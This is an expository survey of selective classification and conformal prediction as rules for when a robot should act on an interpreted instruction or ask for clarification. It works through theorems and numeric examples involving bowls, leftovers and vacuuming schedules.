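# Selective prediction and conformal prediction sets as rules for when to act on an interpreted goal

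## Two ways to decide when a prediction may be acted on

Selective prediction and conformal prediction are machine learning methods for deciding how far to trust a model's output on a particular case. A selective predictor may decline to answer. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The idea of declining to answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 and 1970. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s. Both methods were first used mainly for classification, such as sorting medical images by disease. Roboticists have since used them to decide when a machine may carry out an instruction without checking with the person who gave it.

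*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave". There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction fits either, but the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot can pick a bowl or ask which one the person means. Asking every time would be safe, but it would make the robot nearly useless.

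Choosing a bowl becomes a classification problem once somebody lists the possible answers. A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a list. Here the input is the instruction together with a description of the scene, and the labels are "plastic bowl", "metal bowl" and perhaps a few others. Most classifiers also give each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores usually add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they don't necessarily match how often the classifier is right. Developers fit the classifier on a training set of examples with correct labels. They then use a separate set of labelled examples, the calibration set, to choose a cutoff on the scores. The error rate is the share of cases that get the wrong label.

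### Refusing, or returning a set

A selective classifier is a classifier paired with a rule that decides, for each input, whether to answer or reject. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write it as (f, g), where f picks the label and g accepts or rejects. In practice, g usually accepts an input if the highest confidence score passes a threshold. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compare rejection to a banker who is unsure about a loan application and asks for more documents or an outside opinion before deciding.

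Suppose the robot receives 100 instructions, acts on 80 of them and gets 4 of those 80 wrong. Its acceptance rate, the share of inputs it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it answers, is 5%. The 20 rejected instructions don't count toward selective risk, even if the classifier would have gotten them all wrong. Loosening the threshold raises the acceptance rate and usually lets in more mistakes. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against acceptance rate. Pugnana and colleagues describe two ways of choosing a point on it. A developer can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many inputs as that allows, or set a minimum acceptance rate and make as few errors as possible. Setting a maximum selective risk seems the natural choice where a mistake can start a fire.

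All of this depends on wrong answers scoring lower than right ones. Rabanser (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that making the scores match observed frequencies does not by itself repair a bad ordering. If a classifier gives its mistakes higher scores than its correct answers, a threshold keeps the mistakes. Pugnana and colleagues note that the most common confidence score, the largest output of a neural network's final layer, can be high for both right and wrong answers. They compared 18 selective methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner.

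A conformal predictor uses the same scores differently. For each example in the calibration set, the developer looks up the score that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose that score was at least 0.10 in about nine cases out of ten. On a new instruction, the method then returns every label that scores 0.10 or more. (The exact cutoff includes a small correction for the size of the calibration set.) If the new instruction comes from the same source as the calibration examples, this prediction set contains the correct label about nine times in ten. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress that the guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces large sets.

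Acting on a prediction set requires a further rule. Ren and colleagues use the obvious one, in which the robot carries out the label if the set contains only one and otherwise asks the person to choose. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats one-label sets, or singletons, as often the most desirable outcome and offers a method that aims to produce more of them.

With that rule in place, the two approaches look very alike. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) notes that any conformal predictor becomes a selective classifier if every set without exactly one label counts as a refusal. But the refusals can have different causes. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of two labels, where the set can hold both, one or neither. A set with both labels signals ambiguity, as with the two bowls.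 An empty set signals that neither label fits well, as might happen if the only thing on the counter were a casserole dish. The system would need to ask the person a different question in each case.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

In selective classification, "coverage" is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, but in conformal prediction it is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. A robot that always returned the full list of options, and so always asked for clarification, would have 0% coverage in the first sense and 100% in the second. This section calls the first quantity "acceptance rate" and the second "set coverage".

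Set coverage and acceptance rate are easy to confuse because their values are often close. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares the two methods on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants labeled by what the user wants. With a permitted error of 10%, the conformal sets contained the correct label for 90.4% of requests. They held 1.67 labels on average, so many requests came back with more than one candidate. The selective classifier gave a single answer to 94.0% of requests, with a guaranteed selective risk of 6.3%. On a second dataset with 20 possible intents and a permitted error of 20%, the average set held 4.77 labels, so a system that acted only on one-label sets would probably have to ask users what they meant much of the time.

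Set coverage also differs from accuracy on the cases where the system acts. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, show this with a two-label task and 90% set coverage. If 80% of cases get only the correct label, 10% get both labels and 10% get only the wrong label, acting on the one-label sets fails in 10 cases out of 90, or about 11%. If 90% of cases get both labels and 10% get only the wrong label, coverage is still 90%, but acting on the one-label sets fails every time.

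That second outcome is an extreme, and Mehrtens and colleagues note that one-label predictions are often more accurate than the rest. They attribute this to the classifier's scores and conclude that anyone who wants reliable single answers should use a selective method designed for that. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues are more favourable to acting on one-label sets, at least when there are only two possible labels. However, they derive a separate error rate for those sets, and neither group applies the 90% guarantee to the acted-on cases alone.

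The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases but not necessarily within any particular subgroup. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin-disease classifier whose patients are 95% white and 5% black. Set coverage could be 92% for the white patients and 62% for the black patients, and the average would still be about 90%. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Roughly, the new case must not stand out from the calibration cases by where or when it arose. Any difference between the cases used for calibration and those met in use is a distribution shift, such as when a robot is calibrated in homes with one bowl on the counter and then sold to restaurants.

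### Three versions of the agreement region

The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all remaining candidates give the same answer or allow the same action. The system acts on inputs in this region and asks about the rest. Agreement on an action is easier to get than agreement on a label. If the candidates are "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl", the robot doesn't know which bowl to lift, but opening the microwave door is right in either case, so it can do that while it waits for an answer. The hard part of the definition is deciding which candidates remain, because each method rules out candidates differently.

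In the strictest version, the candidates are hypotheses, which are rules that assign a label to every input. The developer chooses a class of hypotheses, and the system discards any that get a training example wrong. Those that remain form the version space. For examples that arrive one at a time, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a rule that predicts if and only if all classifiers that have been right so far agree. Suppose that in every training example the person wanted the plastic bowl, which was also the one nearest the robot. "Take the nearest bowl" and "take the microwave-safe bowl" both remain. If the plastic bowl is nearest today, they agree and the robot acts. If the metal bowl is nearest, they disagree and the robot asks. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this rule never errs if the class contains the true hypothesis.

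Computing what a whole version space agrees on is usually hard. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, makes it manageable by assuming a limit on how fast a classifier's preference for one label over the others can change between similar inputs. A labelled example then rules out all other labels in a neighbourhood around it, and the method predicts only where a single label is left. The output resembles a conformal set, but it lists the labels that the assumptions allow, with no guarantee of how often the true label is among them. Khosravani states that the guarantee covers agreement, and that correctness needs further conditions.

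The threshold rule and the one-label rule apply to labels instead of hypotheses, and both use the scores of a single fitted classifier. Under the threshold rule, the system acts if the top label scores high enough. Under the conformal rule, it acts if exactly one label passes the calibrated cutoff. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75, the conformal cutoff is 0.10 as above, and there are five options. If the plastic bowl scores 0.80, the metal bowl 0.15, and the other three options 0.05 in total, the threshold rule acts, but the conformal set contains both bowls, so the robot asks. If the plastic bowl instead scores 0.70 and no other option scores above 0.08, the threshold rule rejects, but the conformal set contains only the plastic bowl, so the robot acts.

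With this kind of score, the conformal rule therefore depends on the runner-up's score as well as the top label's, while the threshold rule depends only on the top label's. The two rules coincide if they share a cutoff above 0.5, since two labels cannot both score more than half. Raising the threshold can only shrink the region in which the system acts. Requiring higher set coverage lowers the conformal cutoff, so more labels enter the sets and fewer sets hold exactly one label. But requiring very little coverage raises the cutoff until even the top label drops out, and an empty set also triggers a question. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a band of permitted error rates within which a given input gets a one-label set. The band runs from the rate at which the second label drops out to the rate at which the last one does.

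The difference between these score-based rules and the version-space rule matters more. In the earlier example, the plastic bowl was always nearest in the robot's training examples. If the fitted classifier has learned "nearest", it may give the metal bowl a score of 0.95 when that bowl is nearest. The robot then acts under the threshold rule, and also under the conformal rule, since no other label can reach 0.10. It asks only under the version-space rule, which keeps the rival hypothesis that fits the training examples equally well. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that the best rule for guaranteeing zero error is not a threshold on scores. In this example, a threshold fails because a score from one fitted classifier carries no information about the hypotheses that the training procedure passed over.

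The version-space rule can fail when the chosen class of hypotheses is too narrow. If the class contains only rules about position, every surviving hypothesis may point to the metal bowl, and the robot acts on the wrong goal because they all agree. A richer class makes this less likely, but it also leaves more surviving hypotheses that can disagree, so the robot asks more often. Developers sometimes compromise by training several networks and rejecting inputs on which their predictions differ, or, as Rabanser does, by comparing snapshots of one network saved during training. Both methods sample only a few hypotheses, and a few similar networks can easily make the same mistakes.

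### What a person means, treated as a label

A goal interpretation is a candidate reading of what a person wants done, treated as a label to be predicted. In Ren and colleagues' setup, each scenario consists of an environment, an instruction and a goal. The goal can be a set of acceptable end states that the instruction only partly specifies. A language model drafts four candidate next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The developers then label the correct option in each of several hundred scenarios and use these as the calibration set, after which the mathematics is the same as for images.

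The label is harder to check when the prediction is about a person's goal. A pathologist can look again at a tissue slide, but what someone meant by "the bowl" is a fact about that person, and the calibration set records it only as well as somebody could report or guess it. There may also be more than one right answer, since someone with two plastic bowls might be happy with either. The list of options comes from a model, so the right reading can be missing from it. The fifth option is meant for that case, but it helps only if the classifier scores it highly when the right reading is missing.

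Suppose, too, that the person was thinking of the metal bowl and had forgotten what metal does in a microwave. The label "metal bowl" is then a correct reading of the instruction, but a robot that acts on it starts a fire. Choosing a cutoff cannot settle whether the calibration set should label this case "metal bowl" or "ask", because that requires deciding what counts as the person's goal.

To do what the person meant, a system that acts only inside one of these regions needs a low error rate on the cases where it acts alone. That rate must also stay low in kitchens unlike those in the calibration set, and the recorded labels must match what people want. The theorems mainly concern the error rate, and they hold only under assumptions about where the cases come from.

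## Theorems about classifiers that may reject

The oldest theorem about rejection assumes that the developer knows the exact probability of every label for every input, which no kitchen robot's developer does. The theorem still explains why confidence thresholds are so common and what goes wrong when the confidence scores are only estimates.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) wrote about character-recognition machines and weighted errors, rejections and correct answers separately. The 1970 form, now known as Chow's rule, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, d to a rejection and 0 to a correct answer.

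Suppose the most probable label for an input has probability p, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one, and d for rejecting. Answering with that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, the lowest of any label. Chow's rule is therefore to reject when 1 − p is greater than d, or equivalently when p is below 1 − d. If asking "which bowl?" is a twentieth as bad as heating the wrong one, d is 0.05, and the robot should act only when one bowl has a probability of at least 95%.

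Changing d moves the classifier along its risk-coverage curve. For example, suppose a task has two labels and the top label's probability, p, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With d at 0.1, the classifier answers when p is at least 0.9, so it answers 20% of inputs and gets 5% of those wrong on average. With d at 0.2, it answers 40% of inputs and gets 10% of those wrong. With d at 0.5, it answers every input and gets 25% wrong.

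No rule has a lower selective risk than Chow's rule at the same acceptance rate. Chow's rule takes the option with the lower expected loss on every input, so no rule can have a lower total expected loss. A rule with the same acceptance rate and a lower selective risk would have a lower total, because its loss from rejections would be the same and its loss from errors would be smaller.

It can be hard for the developer to choose a value for d. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot, where it is difficult to say how bad a needless handover to the driver is compared with a driving error. Capping selective risk avoids this problem, but *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that, except in special cases, nobody had formally shown which strategy is best under such a cap, even when the probabilities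 are known. If the probabilities are exact, the natural strategy is to accept the most certain inputs first and stop when the average error reaches the cap.

However, the cap applies to the average error rate over accepted inputs. In the example above, a 5% cap gives the same threshold as d = 0.1, so the least certain input that the classifier accepts has a 10% chance of being wrong. A robot with a selective risk of 5% may therefore act on a single instruction when its chance of being wrong is twice that.

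Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier overestimates the probability of "plastic bowl" by ten percentage points and estimates "metal bowl" correctly, a stricter threshold for plastic bowls corrects the error. A stricter threshold doesn't help if the classifier overestimates that probability in dim kitchens and underestimates it in bright ones.

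Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, propose instead rejecting inputs for which the predicted probability is unreliable. Their example is a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. With a small d, Chow's rule rejects this patient because neither outcome is close to certain, yet 30% may be what the doctor needs to know. Their system would report the 30% if the figure appeared reliable. That suits a person who will make the decision, but a robot deciding whether to lift a bowl still needs one label with a high probability.

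### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Another group of theorems doesn't use probabilities for individual inputs and sets the far stricter goal of making no mistakes on the inputs that the classifier answers. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces answers "yes" only when the right answer is yes, "no" only when the right answer is no, and "I don't know" otherwise. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require that, with high probability, the program gives that output on only a small share of inputs.

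Their example is the tax concept of a dependent. The full definition is too complicated to learn at once, so a teacher breaks it into simple pieces, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches them one at a time. For each piece, the learner keeps a list of every formula that fits the examples so far. It uses an example in a later lesson only if, for each earlier piece, all the formulas on that piece's list give the same value for the example. The finished program can then classify ordinary relatives correctly and output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died.

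El-Yaniv and Wiener apply the same test of unanimity to any class of hypotheses, and call the resulting version-space rule the consistent selective strategy. The rule never errs if the true hypothesis is in the class and every training label is correct. The true hypothesis then fits all the training examples, so it is in the version space. If every hypothesis in the version space gives an input the same label, that label must be right, because the true hypothesis gives it too. This argument doesn't depend on where the input came from, so it still holds when inputs change after training.

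The same rule also accepts as many inputs as any zero-error rule can. Suppose another rule labels an input x on which two hypotheses in the version space disagree. Its label contradicts at least one of them, say h. Since h fits every training example, the training data would be the same if h were the truth. The other rule would then give x the same label and be wrong, so it cannot guarantee zero error for every possible truth.

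Choosing at random whether to answer does not get around this. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) points out that the theorem covers only rules that have zero error with certainty, so a rule that has zero error with, say, 99% probability might reject less.

For a class with N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule, which answers only when certain, rejects at most (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m of new inputs. Here m is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and the examples and new inputs are drawn independently from the same source. With 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the bound is about 1% for 10 hypotheses and about 70% for 1,000. A classifier that always answers, using any hypothesis that fits the examples, has a much lower bound on its error rate, because that bound depends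 on N only through its logarithm. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, its error rate is very probably under 1%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the bound on rejections is close to the best possible. The bad case is a class in which each hypothesis labels a single input "yes" and everything else "no". Each "no" example then rules out only one hypothesis, so the classifier must keep rejecting the inputs it hasn't seen.

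Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce how often a system has to ask. Balsubramani describes a method for inputs that arrive one at a time, where somebody reveals the right answer after each. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and two labels. A system that must never err may have to ask up to 9,999 times, because a question might eliminate only one hypothesis. A system that may err once can predict the majority label whenever at most 100 hypotheses disagree with it, and ask otherwise. Each question then eliminates more than 100 hypotheses, and a mistake leaves at most 100, so the system asks at most 200 times. A household that can tolerate one wrong bowl would probably prefer the robot that may err once, but it might not if the wrong bowl could start a fire.

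### Leftovers and vacuuming

How much a classifier must give up to be certain varies widely, as two simple classes of hypothesis show. In the first, a person wants the robot to throw away leftovers once they pass a certain age. Each hypothesis is a cutoff between 0 and 10 days. Each example gives the age of one container and whether the person wanted it thrown away, and the ages are spread evenly over that range.

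Suppose the true cutoff is 5 days. After some examples, the version space holds every cutoff between the oldest container the person kept and the youngest one they threw away. The robot acts on containers outside that gap and asks about those inside it. If the ten days are scaled to a line of length 1, the chance that none of the m examples falls within a distance s above the cutoff is (1 − s)^m. Integrating over s gives an average distance of about 1/(m + 1) to the nearest example above, and the same holds below, so the rejected gap averages about 2/(m + 1). With 99 examples, that is 2% of the line, or about five hours out of ten days.

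If the robot starts with no examples, asks about every container it rejects and remembers the answers, it needs even less help than this suggests. It already knows the right label for each container it accepts, so it learns as much as if the person had labelled them all. Summing the chance of rejection over the first 1,000 containers gives an expected total of about 14 questions.

In the second class, each hypothesis is an interval of the day during which the person wants the robot to vacuum. The interval can have any length, including zero, which means "never". So far every example has been a time when the person did not want vacuuming, and the robot must now decide whether to vacuum at 3:17 in the afternoon. "Never" fits all the examples, and so does an interval lasting a fraction of a second around 3:17, provided no example fell at exactly that moment. These two hypotheses disagree about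 3:17, so the zero-error robot has to ask. The same is true of any other new time, however many examples it has seen. If the person never wants vacuuming, a robot that never vacuumed would always be right, but the zero-error robot would keep asking forever.

A single "yes" example solves the problem. Once the robot knows one time when the person wants vacuuming, the interval must include it, and only the stretches around its two ends remain in doubt. But if the true interval lasts 15 minutes a day, there is about a 35% chance that 100 examples at random times all miss it. Because the wish rarely applies, it is better to ask the person for a "yes" example at the start than to collect more random examples.

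### Measuring the disagreement

El-Yaniv and Wiener distinguish these cases by the smallest number of training examples that would produce the same version space. For the leftovers, that number is two, because only the examples on either side of the gap matter. For vacuuming with only "no" examples, all the examples are needed, because dropping any one of them lets a tiny interval back into the version space. The developer can find this number only after collecting the data.

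The disagreement coefficient, due to the learning theorist Steve Hanneke, does not depend on the training sample. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines it using a hypothesis f and all the hypotheses that differ from f on at most a share r of inputs. The share of inputs on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r above a chosen minimum.

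For the leftovers, the cutoffs within r of the true one disagree only on a stretch of length 2r around it, so the coefficient is 2. For vacuuming, if the truth is "never", every interval shorter than r is in the group. Together these intervals cover the whole day, so the hypotheses disagree everywhere and the ratio is 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks. If the true interval lasts 15 minutes, or 1/96 of the day, the ratio peaks at about 96.

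After m noise-free training examples, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv explain, the surviving hypotheses differ from the truth on at most about 1/m of inputs, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying that fraction by the coefficient bounds the share of inputs that the classifier rejects. They also prove a converse, that rejections fall at roughly this rate only if the coefficient grows very slowly as r shrinks.

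*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) describes a related test, which looks at the inputs on which nearby hypotheses still disagree as r shrinks towards zero. If those inputs have zero probability, the disagreement coefficient grows more slowly than 1/r and is still of some use. In the leftovers example, the hypotheses still disagree only at the cutoff itself, but in the vacuuming example, if the person never wants vacuuming, they still disagree about every time of day.

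The star number gives a worst case for a developer who doesn't know where the inputs will come from. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a base hypothesis and, for each input, another hypothesis that differs from the base on that input and none of the others. For cutoffs it is 2. A cutoff between two containers can move down to change only the younger one's label or up to change only the older one's, but with three containers, wherever the cutoff starts, at least one label can't be changed alone. For intervals the star number is infinite, because however many points in time are chosen, a tiny interval can contain any one of them and none of the others.

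*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that, for any distribution of inputs, the share on which the version space disagrees after m examples is at most a constant times (star number + log(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. The star number is also the largest value that the disagreement coefficient can take. If the star number is infinite, the robot can still have to ask about nearly every request after many examples. Suppose that requests fall on a million fixed times of day, all equally likely, and the person never wants vacuuming. After 1,000 examples, at least 999,000 of those times are new to the robot, and it asks about every one.

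An infinite star number rules out good results for some sources of inputs, but not all. Linear classifiers, which divide inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, also have an infinite star number, since a line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with inputs on two facing arcs, in which a linear classifier that must never err rejects everything. But they also show that if the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the share it accepts approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

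The rule is also practical for linear classifiers. The test adds a new input to the training set with one label and checks whether a line still separates the two classes, then repeats this with the other label. If a line exists both times, the version space disagrees on the input and the classifier rejects it. For neural networks, some network in the class can usually fit either label, so the rule would reject nearly everything.

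### When some labels are wrong

All of this assumes correct labels. Suppose the person's cutoff is 5 days and one container they kept is recorded as thrown away. If it was 2 days old and the person kept others that were 3 and 4 days old, no cutoff fits all the examples, so the version space is empty and the developer finds out that something is wrong. But if it was 4.9 days old and was the oldest one kept, the surviving cutoffs lie between the age of the next oldest kept container, perhaps 4.8 days, and 4.9 days. They all agree on throwing away a container that is 4.95 days old, which the person would keep, and the developer gets no sign of the mistake.

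If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 100 examples contains at least one wrong label about 63% of the time. Records of what people wanted surely contain some wrong labels, because people misspeak and labellers guess.

A noise-tolerant version keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within some slack of the lowest in the class, and answers only when all of them agree. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with high probability, such a classifier can match the best hypothesis in the class on every input it answers. This property, called pointwise competitiveness, is much weaker than correctness, because the classifier also repeats the best hypothesis's mistakes.

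The slack has to be wide enough that an unlucky sample does not exclude the best hypothesis, and a wider slack makes the robot ask more often. Suppose there are 1,000 leftovers examples, the true cutoff is in the middle of the range, 10% of the labels have been flipped at random, and δ is 5%. By Balsubramani's formula, the slack is more than 50 percentage points. No cutoff has an error rate more than about 40 points above the best one's, so none is excluded and the robot asks about every container. With 100,000 examples the slack is between 7 and 8 points, and the robot still asks about nearly a fifth of containers.

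Gelbhart and El-Yaniv use a slack that shrinks when the best hypothesis makes few errors. On the same 100,000 examples, this slack is about 2 points, and the robot asks about roughly 5% of containers. With the original agreement rule and no noise, it would ask about 0.002% of them.

In the noisy case, the classifier checks agreement on a new input by finding the hypothesis with the lowest training error among those that contradict the best one on that input. If that error is within the slack, the classifier rejects the input. Finding this hypothesis exactly is generally intractable, so in practice developers would have to approximate it, and the guarantee may not hold for the approximation.

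### A tested threshold for a trained network

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, does not depend on the hypothesis class. It starts with a trained network and a confidence score for the network's answers, and uses fresh labelled examples to choose a threshold on the score. Given a target error rate and a permitted chance of failure δ, it tries to accept as many inputs as it can while keeping selective risk below the target.

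The central step puts an upper limit on selective risk at one threshold. Suppose the network answers 80 of the fresh examples and gets 4 wrong. Its observed error rate is 5%, but its true error rate may be higher. The binomial distribution gives the chance of 4 or fewer errors in 80 for any true error rate. That chance is 5% if the true rate is about 11%, and smaller if the true rate is higher, so with 95% confidence the selective risk is at most about 11%. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this exact calculation instead of simpler formulas that give looser limits.

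To choose the threshold, the method sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search. At each step, it calculates the upper limit for the middle threshold, then moves to a looser threshold if the limit is below the target and a stricter one otherwise. With m examples, this takes about log₂ m steps. The limit could be wrong by chance at each step, so the method divides δ by the number of steps.

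One experiment used a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. Thresholds were chosen on about 5,000 images and tested on about 5,000 others, with δ at 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. The test error stayed below the calculated limit at every target tried on this collection.

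The number of examples limits how low a risk the method can certify. With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, so each gets a δ of about 0.008%. Even if the network makes no errors on the inputs it accepts, the method needs at least 943 accepted examples to certify a selective risk below 1%. The robot calibrations in the previous section used several hundred scenarios, too few for a guarantee this strict.

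The proof also has a gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv treat each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search picks its thresholds from the same examples that test them, and each choice depends on earlier results. A cautious repair is to divide δ by the number of places where the search could stop, at most 5,000 here, instead of by 13. This raises the minimum from 943 error-free examples to about 1,535, a substantial increase that doesn't undermine the method.

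Unlike the agreement rule, this method needs no assumption about which hypotheses are possible, and it tolerates a poor confidence score. If the score ranks wrong answers above right ones, the search may end with a limit far above the target, but the limit still holds and the developer can see it. The method does need a fresh, correctly labeled sample drawn independently from the same source as the inputs in use. Suppose the network confidently picks the nearest bowl, and the nearest bowl is metal in 1 home in 200. The method will count the few such cases in the fresh sample as errors. It may still certify a selective risk below 1%, and the robot will then act on the wrong bowl in every one of those homes.

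## Theorems about conformal prediction sets

Like the tested threshold of Geifman and El-Yaniv, conformal prediction works with any trained classifier and a fresh set of labelled examples. But its guarantee is for the prediction sets of all inputs taken together, and a robot that acts only when the set contains one label needs a guarantee for the inputs where it acts.

### From calibration scores to a prediction set

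Split conformal prediction, the version in the earlier examples, is named for the developer's split of the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the procedure with a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. The simplest such score is one minus the classifier's confidence, so a bowl with a confidence of 0.80 gets a score of 0.20.

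The developer calculates the misfit score of the correct label for each of the n calibration cases, sorts these scores from smallest to largest, and uses the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. Here α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.90, the set contains every label with confidence of at least 0.10, the same cutoff as in the earlier examples.

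This set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The new input's correct label has a misfit score, although we can't calculate it until we know which label is correct. Exchangeability makes this score equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 99 calibration scores. If it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it can't exceed the cutoff, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set includes the correct label. This happens with probability 90%. If it is among the ten largest, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, and the set excludes the correct label. Ties can't lower the probability of including the correct label, because a label whose score equals the cutoff is included.

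The argument holds even if the classifier's scores are unrelated to the right answer. Each of the robot's five options then passes the cutoff about 90% of the time, whether it is correct or not, so the set holds about 4.5 options on average. The argument does require that the classifier learned from data other than the calibration cases. Classifiers usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so if the calibration cases were among them, their misfit scores would be too low and so would the cutoff.

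Rounding up matters when the calibration set is small. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method must return every label. A useful set requires at least nine cases at 90% coverage and 99 at 99%. Rounding can also push set coverage above the target, but by less than 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. With 100 cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 91 and set coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

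Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues compare the split method with the older full version, which sets no data aside. The full version tries each possible label on the new input, scores the result together with all past examples, and keeps the label if it isn't too unusual among them. If someone reveals the correct label after each prediction, and the method breaks ties at random, the misses are independent and each prediction misses with probability exactly α. However, the method must score all the examples again for every candidate label. Split conformal prediction avoids that work, but its misses are not independent, because every prediction depends on the same cutoff.

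### One calibration set

A manufacturer might calibrate once and sell thousands of robots with the same cutoff. The 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the manufacturer could have collected, as well as over all instructions. The set it did collect may have produced a cutoff that is too low, in which case every robot falls short of 90%.

If the cases are independent draws from one source, this probability is easy to calculate. For a given cutoff, set coverage is the share of all possible cases in which the correct label's misfit score is no higher than the cutoff. With 99 calibration cases, set coverage is below 85% exactly when at least 90 of the calibration cases fall among the 85% of all possible cases with the lowest scores. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is about 6%. The same calculation shows that set coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration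 sets.

In general, set coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the rank of the cutoff. Here the parameters are 90 and 10, so coverage averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

With 99 cases, a manufacturer who wants to be 95% sure that this particular cutoff gives at least 90% set coverage should use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Set coverage then averages 95%, so the sets are larger and the robot asks more often.

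Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a simpler correction, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a permitted miss rate of 10% and δ of 5%, the correction is 12.3 points with 99 cases, which is more than the permitted rate, so it can't be used. With 1,000 cases it is 3.9 points, so the developer has to calibrate for a miss rate of 6.1%, while the exact Beta calculation would allow about 8.5%.

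### One input

The most useful guarantee would hold for each input separately, so that for this instruction in this kitchen, the set would contain the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, note that such a guarantee would also hold for whichever cases a system selects, as long as the cases are independent and the system selects them by their inputs alone. If coverage is at least 90% at every input, it is at least 90% over any collection of inputs.

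No method can offer this without assumptions about where the cases come from, unless its sets are nearly useless. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani studied the limits of such guarantees in a 2021 paper that Jin and Ren cite. The argument for a finite list of labels starts with one input, such as a camera image of a kitchen, that practically never recurs exactly. A second world could differ from ours only in a tiny neighbourhood of that image, where the correct label is always "casserole dish". The neighbourhood can be so small that a calibration set almost certainly contains no case from it, so the method receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same set. Since the guarantee has to hold in the second world too, the set must contain "casserole dish" about 90% of the time. The same is true of every other label.

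So with five options, the set must hold about 4.5 of them on average, the same as for a classifier with meaningless scores. Sets therefore omit half an option on average. A single-label set omits four, so at most one set in eight can have just one label. A method can satisfy the guarantee without using the input, by returning all five options nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

Assumptions can rule out the second world. Khosravani's limit on how fast a classifier's preferences can change is one example, but whoever uses it has to justify it for their task.

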